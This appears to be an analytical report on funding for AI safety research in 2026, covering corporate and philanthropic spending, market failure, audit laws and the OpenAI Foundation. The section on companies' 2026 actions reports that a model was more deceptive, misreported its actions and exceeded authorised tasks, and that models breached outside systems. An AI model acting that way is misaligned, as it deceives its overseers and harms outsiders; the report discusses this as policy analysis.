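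Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best starting point for estimating what companies spend on internal safety research. About 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. Six percent of that is $356 million, or about $710 million over a full year.

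Anthropic has 5,300 employees. If 6 percent of them work on safety and each costs $500,000 a year, salaries add about $160 million, for a total of roughly $870 million.

This estimate could easily be wrong by half. One week may not be typical, and the $5.93 billion includes internal uses that Anthropic may not count as research. On the other hand, Anthropic counted computing as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally, and its total computing was growing quickly. Its share prospectus doesn't give a figure for safety research, according to *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* in The Indian Express.

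OpenAI, Google and the other large developers don't seem to publish anything comparable. The table is based on the assumption that together they spend between half and three times as much as Anthropic. The figures for companies also include $10 million to $100 million for outside research, such as OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project and the $250 million of computing the chip maker Nvidia has promised British researchers over five years.

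| Estimated spending, 2026 | Outside the companies only | With the companies' internal research |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $1.2bn | $1.2bn |
| Governments | $0.05bn–$0.2bn | $0.05bn–$0.2bn |
| Companies | $0.01bn–$0.1bn | $1.3bn–$3.6bn |
| Philanthropy's share | 80–95% | 24–47% |

By the first count, philanthropy leads by a wide margin. By the second, companies lead if those other than Anthropic together spend more than about $330 million on safety, which seems very likely since they include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Even if the estimate for Anthropic is double the true figure, the others would need to spend only about $770 million for companies to lead.

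Most of the estimated company spending is on computing, while outside organisations spend a much larger share of their money on people. A philanthropic dollar may therefore pay for more researchers than a company dollar, but fewer experiments on the largest models.

The definition of safety research affects the result even more than the treatment of companies. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted only about $12 million of Open Philanthropy's 2024 giving as technical alignment and oversight research, compared with $168 million in Coefficient's own broader category. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, a news site, so Transformer had no obvious reason to understate the figure. By this narrow definition, even the largest donor may have spent less than the British government, since ARIA's programme alone would average about $16 million a year over five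 years. The companies' totals would presumably shrink too, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

### From non-profits to companies

Outside funders have more influence than the second count suggests, because companies have adopted several ideas from organisations that depend on donations.

The clearest recent example is Epoch AI's scale for rating how much of a research task an AI system does by itself. Coefficient had supported Epoch for about four years, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $8.5 million from Coefficient in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. In September 2026 Anthropic used the scale to report that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. This means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic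 has promised to publish such figures regularly.

This is good evidence of influence because the company adopted a specific method. If it had only shared an interest in measuring progress, it might have invented its own. But Coefficient's influence was indirect. Much of its money was for Epoch's general work, so it probably affected the result by choosing the organisation rather than by asking for the scale, much as HHMI chooses scientists and lets them pick their subjects. Anthropic also rated its own work and decided when to publish.

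A measure called the time horizon spread in a similar way. It comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and is funded mainly by donations. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that one of the company's models could work for at least 16 hours as evidence of how fast AI is improving. This shows less influence than the Epoch case, since a company can quote a flattering measure without changing what it does.

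METR also helped develop safety frameworks, in which a company lists dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the precautions it will take if tests find them. METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit, and tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before the model's release in March 2023. Anthropic published the first such framework that September and credited the team with helping to develop it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish their own frameworks. Within about two years, an idea that donors had helped pay for became a commitment to governments. But the companies' own researchers were working on the same problems and might have produced something similar later without METR.

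The next test of donors' influence may be a prize of $5 million to $20 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It will reward the first inspections in which leading AI companies check each other for security risks, such as models escaping from their test environments. If the companies do this on the prize's terms, that will be strong evidence that a donor can change company behaviour. The money alone is unlikely to persuade them, since $20 million is about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

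### Models, computing and staff

Companies decide how much of their evidence outsiders see. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks from the company's own models and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the case rested on a survey of model use, which METR thought had too few respondents and overly coarse questions. METR also objected to Anthropic presenting its evidence in summary form. The review shows that a donor-funded group can publicly criticise a company's safety case, but METR could not gather the missing evidence itself.

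Anthropic has since offered outsiders more access. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to host evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. This could give donors much more influence per dollar, because they could fund evaluators who have that access. However, the access would still depend on Anthropic's permission, and it would not bring any control over the speed of development. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept the evaluators even if other companies do not, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

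The cost of computing is a large obstacle for researchers outside the AI companies. Redwood's grant is about $35 million a year for all its work, roughly a twentieth of what Anthropic may spend on computing for safety alone. Coefficient now encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, and for higher salaries to compete for staff. It also hopes employees of the leading AI companies will leave to start safety organisations.

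Donors can sometimes win that competition. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute when it launched the Alignment Project in 2025, DIGIT reported. In 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Irving. That is about four times the size of the Alignment Project's first round.

Coefficient's main advantage is how quickly it can use uncommitted money. It approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after first discussing the idea. A typical grant needs approval from only the person who investigated it and one other. This lets Coefficient start new subjects faster than any government, but it also means two people can decide whether a project exists.

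### Dependence on a few fortunes

Coefficient provided 72 percent of the 2025 philanthropy in Manifund's table. Its share is expected to fall to 54 percent in 2026 because other donors are increasing their giving even faster. That share slightly understates how concentrated the funding is, since Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million in grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

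A researcher whom Coefficient turns down therefore has more alternatives than a year earlier, but few that could replace a large grant. Coefficient Giving's own *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that a wider range of donors would make the field more resilient and let it explore more research directions.

Some of the money also depends on the success of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI, accounts for about 13 percent of the philanthropy expected in 2026. Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic. In 2025, to avoid profiting personally, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a non-profit they have not named, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Most of their wealth came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also develops AI.

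Two funders have adopted rules to protect their independence. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient sometimes invests in AI companies, but by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the policies it pays others to study.

### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company, its founders and its employees have promised far more to charity than AI safety has ever received, but have paid out very little so far. The last three rows come from UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which reports TechCrunch estimates based on a share price of about $95.

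| Promise | Estimated value | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent of the seven founders' shares | $112bn at the initial price | Not legally binding |
| Employees' pledges | $23bn | Depends on employees keeping them |
| Company shares to match employees' gifts | $53bn | Anthropic has reserved the shares, but transfers them only when employees give |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80bn | The fund has the shares, but Anthropic owns the fund |

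The value of the founders' promise has risen with the share price. When they announced it in January 2026, Fortune (2026) valued it only in the "tens of billions". Its value could fall just as fast. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* confirms that the pledges are non-binding. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

The four promises add up to $268 billion. One percent of that each year would be $2.7 billion, more than all the philanthropy expected for AI safety in 2026, but nobody has promised the field that share. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, and charities for global health and animal welfare also hope for employees' money. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that AI safety will be among the main beneficiaries, but employees can move their shares into donor-advised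 funds, which let them claim the tax benefit immediately and choose recipients years later.

AI safety organisations have a recent reason to distinguish money pledged from money paid. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major backer of the field, collapsed in 2022, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that potential recipients still remember it well. Anthropic has a large and growing business, so the comparison with FTX is about the danger of relying on one source of money, not fraud.

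Even if the money arrives, a shortage of grantmakers could limit how quickly it is spent. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by a member of Coefficient's staff, describes dozens of donors who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the next several years but depend on a very small number of advisers. It estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would direct more than $30 million in the first year. At that rate, directing $2.7 billion a year would take about 90 new grantmakers. Manifund estimates that Coefficient now has 75 full-time staff working on AI.

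Large gifts from Anthropic's staff would make AI safety less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but would tie more of its funding to the share price of a company whose models the field is supposed to examine. An evaluator who finds a serious fault in Claude could reduce the wealth of the people who pay for the evaluation. Donors may well accept that, since many joined Anthropic because they worried about AI. But organisations that want to criticise the company freely would be safer with a second large funder that holds none of its shares.

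## Does the market supply too little AI safety research

The market probably supplies too little AI safety research, though the shortage is much less severe than for neglected diseases and depends on the kind of research. AI companies have good commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions. They have weaker reasons to protect people who aren't their customers, and outsiders have little reason to trust a company's checks of its own work.

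### Why companies might do too little

A company will pay for safety work if the work is worth more to the company than it costs. The world as a whole gains if the work is worth more to everyone, the company included, than it costs. Companies therefore leave undone any work for which:

private benefit < cost < benefit to everyone

Suppose a project costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. The catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, including the destruction of the developer, which is worth $500 billion. The project is worth $1 billion to everyone ($10 trillion ÷ 10,000) but only $50 million to the developer ($500 billion ÷ 10,000). That is less than the project costs, so the developer turns it down.

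A richer developer has more to lose. At Anthropic's initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, the same project would be worth $150 million to the company, so the company would go ahead. But it would still reject an equally useful project that cost $200 million. No company can lose more than it is worth, so preventing a disaster that does more damage than that is worth less to the company than to society.

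Smaller harms can also affect outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The harm to the victims doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

A company that publishes safety research also captures only part of the benefit. For example, if it publishes a way to detect deception in AI models, its rivals can use the method for free. Keeping the method secret would deprive the world of much of the benefit, because a rival's model could still cause the catastrophe the method was meant to help prevent.

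A company that delays a model for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful competitor. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a well-known model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues. The model assumes that each company can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. People seem to behave somewhat like this in experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players in a two-person race made more unsafe choices when they were behind. Company directors have far more at stake than players in a game, which could make them either more careful or more desperate.

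*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their combined payoff, they would take 69 months and run a risk of about 4 percent. The companies in this model would therefore prefer to slow down together, even though the calculation leaves out harm to everyone else.

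The prize for winning keeps each company from slowing down on its own. Racing companies accept another month of delay only if it reduces danger about 11 times as much as they would require without a prize. But Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce an assumed speed, and took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model explains how racing could cause a shortage of safety, but doesn't measure the actual shortage.

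Gan also finds that more safety research would help less than a slower pace. If every company raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing but kept racing, the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. This result depends on assuming steeply diminishing returns, so that quadrupling the computing for safety makes learning only one and a half times as fast. If Gan is roughly right, donors who fund safety research are addressing the smaller part of the problem.

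Almost nobody has tested these theories on real companies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and that the case for a shortage relied on economic principles and evidence from other fields.

### Why companies might do enough

A developer's customers lose money when its AI system misbehaves, and the developer bears some of that loss. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers a traveller unqualified legal advice about a cancellation. This hurts the agency's reputation, so the agency will pay more for a safer model. The developer can therefore charge for safety even if it isn't legally liable for the bad advice. Competition between agencies also tends to make them spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits.

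Even here the developer may do too little, because it has to bargain over its fee. Suppose extra safety training would cost the developer $15 million and save ten agencies $2 million each. If the developer has half of the bargaining power, it can raise its fees by only about $10 million in total, so it rejects the training even though its customers would save $20 million. The agencies would gain by paying for the training jointly, but separate negotiations don't lead them to do so.

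Tsoy deliberately leaves catastrophic risks out of the model, which covers faults such as toxic language and bad advice. These faults are common enough that customers notice them and developers can reduce them with more training data.

The fear of exposure may also restrain companies. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which two teams share the market in proportion to their speed, but a team that skips precautions may be found out and earn nothing that round. If skipping precautions doubles a team's speed, its share against a careful rival rises from a half to two thirds. Leaving aside the cost of the precautions and the danger of a disaster, skipping them then raises the team's expected earnings only if the chance of exposure is below one in four. A market can therefore reward safety quite well if outsiders can see which companies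 are careless.

A reputation for safety also attracts staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to fit in with Anthropic's culture, which would mislead rivals about its importance. Rivals could still spend more on safety as a result.

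AI companies probably already spend more on safety than all donors combined, so they must have some private reason to pay for it. But they could spend billions and still spend less than would be best for everyone.

### What the companies did in 2026

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a product for safety even when no law requires it to.

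But paying customers would dislike the same faults, because an assistant that misreports its own work is hard to use. The decision is therefore little evidence of how OpenAI would handle dangers that customers would never notice. OpenAI may also have given up less than it seems. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had added two other GPT-6 models the week before and would soon release more.

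The previous week, OpenAI had also said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks involving external tools, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. By then its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and accessed an Australian health database. The pause suggests that incidents do push a company to invest in safety, whether it fears lawsuits, lost customers or new laws, but in this case outsiders were harmed first.

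Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, without citing an incident of its own as the reason. It also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and was transferring more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If 150 people move and each costs $500,000 a year, the transfer is worth $75 million a year. That is about twice what Coefficient gives Redwood Research annually, so one management decision can direct more money to safety work than a very large grant.

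Some of this work protects Anthropic's own property. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes them harder to steal. This also benefits the public, since a thief could remove a model's safeguards, but a company would want to protect its main asset anyway. The delay to pretraining is better evidence of a sacrifice. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

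Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it was announced, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. However, *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical blog Tech Trenches, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes. Anthropic's October prospectus had also disclosed a delay of more than a month, so part of the news was already public. The blog also notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can confirm when training starts.

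Amodei's proposals are the clearest evidence that competition holds safety back. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. If he thinks every company should wait at least 60 days, competition is a likely reason why his company has promised only 14 on its own. The gap may shrink, since he describes the 14-day rule as an experiment.

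He also wants Congress to let the government block the training or release of dangerous models, and says only a law can ensure that everyone complies. His position is hard to reconcile with the view that the market already supplies enough safety. OpenAI's leaders argued for shared limits the same day, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

Companies can have selfish reasons to ask for rules, though. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues in UA.News' Chinese article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* that a slower race could also save the large companies money, since each new model costs more to build. These motives make a company's request for regulation weaker evidence than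 its behaviour when it has to bear the cost alone, but they don't refute the market-failure argument.

The companies can't easily solve the problem by private agreement either. In September four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow down (Slashdot, *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement*, 2026). An article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, there was still no new law.

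### Compared with neglected diseases

Neglected diseases are a useful standard because the case for a market failure there is unusually clear.

| Question | Neglected diseases | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm? | Mostly poor patients | Customers, the companies themselves, and people everywhere who may not use AI |
| Can they pay for protection? | No, or far too little to repay the research | Customers can; the public could afford it together, but nobody can sell it to each person separately |
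| Do companies have the skills? | Yes, as well as compounds and factories | Yes, as well as the best access to the models |
| Do governments have a reason to act? | A weak one for rich countries, whose own citizens face little danger | A strong one, though they also fear falling behind other countries |

AI safety differs from neglected diseases mainly because AI developers are rich and need their product to work. A drug company loses nothing by ignoring sleeping sickness, but an AI company that ignored safety altogether would soon have an unreliable product. AI safety is therefore closer to dengue than to sleeping sickness, since dengue attracted much more company research once it had spread to richer countries.

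The market also undersupplies research on sleeping sickness and AI safety for different reasons. Patients with sleeping sickness would buy a cure if they had the money. Most people an AI catastrophe might harm live in countries that could afford to prevent it, but prevention is a public good, so each person has a reason to let others pay. Taxes and regulation are the usual answers, and they should be easier to arrange than aid for patients abroad because politicians would be protecting their own voters.

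However, governments also compete with each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that countries may hesitate to adopt measures that slow development if they think others won't do the same. A US law can stop American companies from undercutting each other on safety, but it can't bind Chinese companies.

The comparison suggests that AI safety donors should be more selective than the Gates Foundation needed to be. The foundation could fund almost any good malaria drug and be fairly sure that no company would have paid for it. An AI safety donor could easily spend millions on work that a developer was about to do anyway.

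### Which research companies would pay for

A company has more reason to fund safety research if paying customers would notice when it skipped the work. Customers would notice if a model lied about finishing a task, deleted files without permission or gave dangerous advice, so companies will probably pay for most research on honesty, permissions and everyday reliability. They will probably also pay to protect their models from theft, because they would notice the theft themselves. Tsoy's bargaining problem may still leave this work somewhat underfunded, but a donor's grant might replace money that companies would otherwise have spent.

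Customers would not notice if a company neglected research that mainly protects the public. Such research includes methods for controlling models much more capable than today's, safeguards for models that anyone can download and alter, and studies of how fast the industry should move. Much of this work would be useful only years later, if at all, and its main benefit might be preventing a disaster. Donors and governments have the best reason to fund it.

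A law could also make the companies pay for safety research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that each company devote a minimum share of its computing to safety and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. Auditors would check that it does. Publication would let rivals use the work and discourage a company from passing off capability research as safety. If 6 percent of Anthropic's computing costs about $710 million a year, each further percentage point devoted to safety would add nearly $120 million, about three times the first funding round of Britain's Alignment Project.

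Independent checking is the one kind of safety research that a company can't do for itself, however rich it is, because the results are useful only if outsiders have a reason to believe them. If a company hires a checker, the checker has a reason to keep the company happy. METR avoids that pressure by relying on donations, but donations don't give it a right to see a company's evidence, which is why Amodei's proposal to legally require companies to admit evaluators matters.

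Research on why GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its actions has an obvious commercial use, and it might also help with a future model that deceives people deliberately. It might not help if the later model hides its behaviour in ways that ordinary customers and tests never detect. Donors could leave the misreporting problem to OpenAI and pay for research on whether the solutions still work against deliberate deception.

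### Audit laws as a source of paying customers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. The audit requirement in its law, SB 315 (the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act), applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. From 2028 each of them must hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor must have suitable experience and receive all the materials it needs, according to another law firm, DLA Piper (2026). Similar laws in California and New York do not require audits.

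The Illinois law requires companies to buy independent checks that were previously voluntary. It might create some demand before 2028, because Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one.

The market for audits will probably be small at first. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the Illinois law's computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But the law requires only one audit a year for each large developer, however many models it has. If ten companies each paid between $2 million and $10 million, auditors would earn $20 million to $100 million a year. The number of companies and the price are both guesses, but even $100 million is less than a tenth of what philanthropy probably spent on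 AI safety in 2026.

Weak penalties could further reduce demand for audits. A company faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If an audit costs $5 million, a company that cared only about money might choose to pay the penalty. Most large developers would presumably comply anyway to avoid bad publicity, but the penalty alone gives them little reason to buy a thorough audit.

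The law also creates more demand for auditors than for researchers. Cooley (2026) describes the requirement as an independent audit of a developer's compliance program. An auditor can confirm that a company kept its published promises without checking whether those promises would prevent a disaster. Accountants and lawyers could do much of this auditing without any new science.

Developers hire their own auditors, so they may also look for lenient ones. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee auditing organisations, and Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system. Licensing would help if the government withdrew licences from auditors who missed serious problems.

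The economic models support audits, with some reservations. Tsoy finds that requiring a minimum level of safety in the developer's model never reduces total investment in safety, although a very strict standard could drive the developer out of the market. The result assumes perfect enforcement, which the Illinois penalties are unlikely to achieve. Gan concludes that audits without a limit on speed can reduce risk but would not slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from getting ahead. Gan was analyzing the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, but the Illinois audits also lack a limit on speed.

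Audits could still increase the value of research that donors fund. An auditor needs tests for dangerous abilities, ways to inspect a company's computing records, and standards for judging the company's evidence. Competitors can copy an auditor's methods once they are public, so no single auditor has much reason to pay for developing them. Companies may therefore pay for the audits while donors and governments pay for the research that makes them useful.

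## Could the OpenAI Foundation become a lasting funder of AI safety

The OpenAI Foundation has enough money to support AI safety research for decades, but it hasn't promised to do so. It is the charity that controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. At the end of 2025 it held shares and share rights worth about $167 billion, roughly three times Wellcome's endowment. AI safety has probably received only a small part of what the foundation has given away. Nearly all of the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, whose models safety researchers are supposed to examine.

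### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. The original non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 percent of the company. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) values that stake at around $130 billion.

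The foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If OpenAI issued no new shares in that time, it would have to be worth more than $5 trillion. The foundation's tax filing for 2025 lists $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. Those rights are presumably the warrant.

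Although it owns a minority of the shares, the foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, spent a year reviewing the plan. They accepted it on conditions that included the following:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and not shareholders' profits.
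- The foundation keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can stop the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not be directors of the company.

At first the two boards had almost the same members. In October 2025, seven of the foundation's eight directors were also directors of the company, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*. The exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. Bret Taylor chairs both boards.

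In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano as its second director who doesn't also sit on the company's board. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He can attend the company's board meetings but can't vote. Two other new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, have joined both boards. If nobody has left, nine of the foundation's 11 directors sit on both.

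### Promises and payments

The non-profit gave away very little before the restructuring. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019 (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026), probably because most of the laboratory's work moved into the new subsidiary.

| When | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7.6m | Granted |
| 2025 | About $41m | Granted |
| October 2025 | $25bn for curing diseases and AI resilience | Promised, with no timetable |
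| March 2026 | At least $1bn over the next year | Planned |
| April to December 2026 | $1bn | Approved |
| By December 2026 | Hundreds of millions | Paid |

Nearly all of the foundation's 2025 grant money went to 208 community groups. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) mentions technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans. Grants for everything else, including AI safety, almost certainly totaled no more than $1 million that year.

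The last two rows come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which gives no source for the figures. If the figures are right, the foundation approved a year's planned spending in about eight months. Payments would come later than approvals if many of the grants run for several years.

The $25 billion promise is harder to judge. Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, counts part of the $1 billion towards it. To spend the $25 billion over ten years, the foundation would have to spend $2.5 billion a year on diseases and AI resilience alone. At $1 billion a year, it would need 25 years, and by then much of the research on today's AI systems would be out of date.

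OpenAI the company has made its own $1 billion promise, separate from the foundation's. In September 2026 it offered AI tools, training and technical help to operators of essential American services to defend against cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The $1 billion includes the value of access to OpenAI's own products, so the offer may cost the company less than that. The company also paid for OpenAI's contribution to Britain's Alignment Project, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

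### How much goes to AI safety

The foundation funds AI safety through a broader programme called AI resilience. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* divides the programme into four areas: defending against engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, AI model safety, and the effects of AI on young people. Only AI model safety clearly counts as AI safety research, although some of the work on pandemics and cyberattacks concerns the misuse of AI.

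In June 2026 Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and would share details soon. On 1 October his post was still the latest news on AI resilience on the foundation's website, so the amount for model safety has to be estimated.

The table lists the foundation's largest announcements of 2026. The amounts for Alzheimer's disease and economic futures come from *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026), the health data figure from *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026), and the community figure from *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026).

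| Programme | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI for Alzheimer's disease | $100m |
| Economic futures (AI's effects on jobs and prosperity) | $250m |
| AI resilience | More than $130m |
| Public data for health | More than $125m |
| Community groups | $50m |
| Total | About $655m |

If the four resilience areas received equal amounts, AI model safety got about $33 million, or 3 percent of the $1 billion the foundation approved. That is slightly less than Redwood Research gets from Coefficient in a year.

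The true figure could be much higher, because the announcements leave about $345 million of the $1 billion unexplained. Manifund expected the foundation to give AI safety $250 million in 2026. Under the narrow definition, the foundation would reach that total only if nearly two thirds of the unexplained money went to model safety. Manifund may instead have counted biosecurity and cybersecurity grants as AI safety.

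AI safety received a larger share of grants when the budget was tiny. In 2024 the non-profit gave $1 million to an AI safety fund that has since closed and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on aligning AI systems more capable than people. Together these made up a quarter of the year's grants.

The foundation's plans for model safety are sensible. Taylor mentions independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research. Zaremba acknowledges that AI companies already spend heavily on making their models safe, and wants to support independent institutions and public infrastructure for checking those models. Companies have the least reason to fund this kind of work themselves.

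### What the stake could pay for each year

A charity that wants to last indefinitely can usually spend 3 to 5 percent of its wealth a year, if investment returns cover both the spending and inflation. Wellcome spends 4.8 percent, and HHMI's tax category requires it to spend at least 3.5 percent.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. If that valuation includes the new money and the foundation bought none of the new shares, its stake shrank from 26 percent in October 2025 to about 22 percent. The last two rows of the table use 22 percent and leave out the warrant.

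| Value of the stake | Basis | 3% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $65bn | Half the October 2025 value | $2.0bn | $2.6bn | $3.3bn |
| $130bn | October 2025 | $3.9bn | $5.2bn | $6.5bn |
| $167bn | End of 2025, with the warrant | $5.0bn | $6.7bn | $8.4bn |
| $187bn | Company worth $852bn | $5.6bn | $7.5bn | $9.4bn |
| $275bn | Company worth $1.25tn | $8.3bn | $11.0bn | $13.8bn |

The last row is optimistic, because by early December OpenAI had found only $11 billion of the $20 billion it was seeking at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). But even the lowest figure in the table is about twice what the foundation planned to spend in the year from March 2026.

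No law makes the foundation spend any of these amounts. It is not a private foundation for tax purposes, so it can avoid the 5 percent minimum payout and the limits on owning companies. The $1 billion it approved in 2026 was about 0.6 percent of its assets at the end of 2025.

AI safety's share of the budget matters as much as the payout rate. At 4 percent of $167 billion, the foundation would spend $6.7 billion a year. If 3 percent of that went to model safety, the field would get about $200 million. The share would have to rise to 15 percent to match the $1 billion that Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

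### Compared with Wellcome, Hughes and Novo Nordisk

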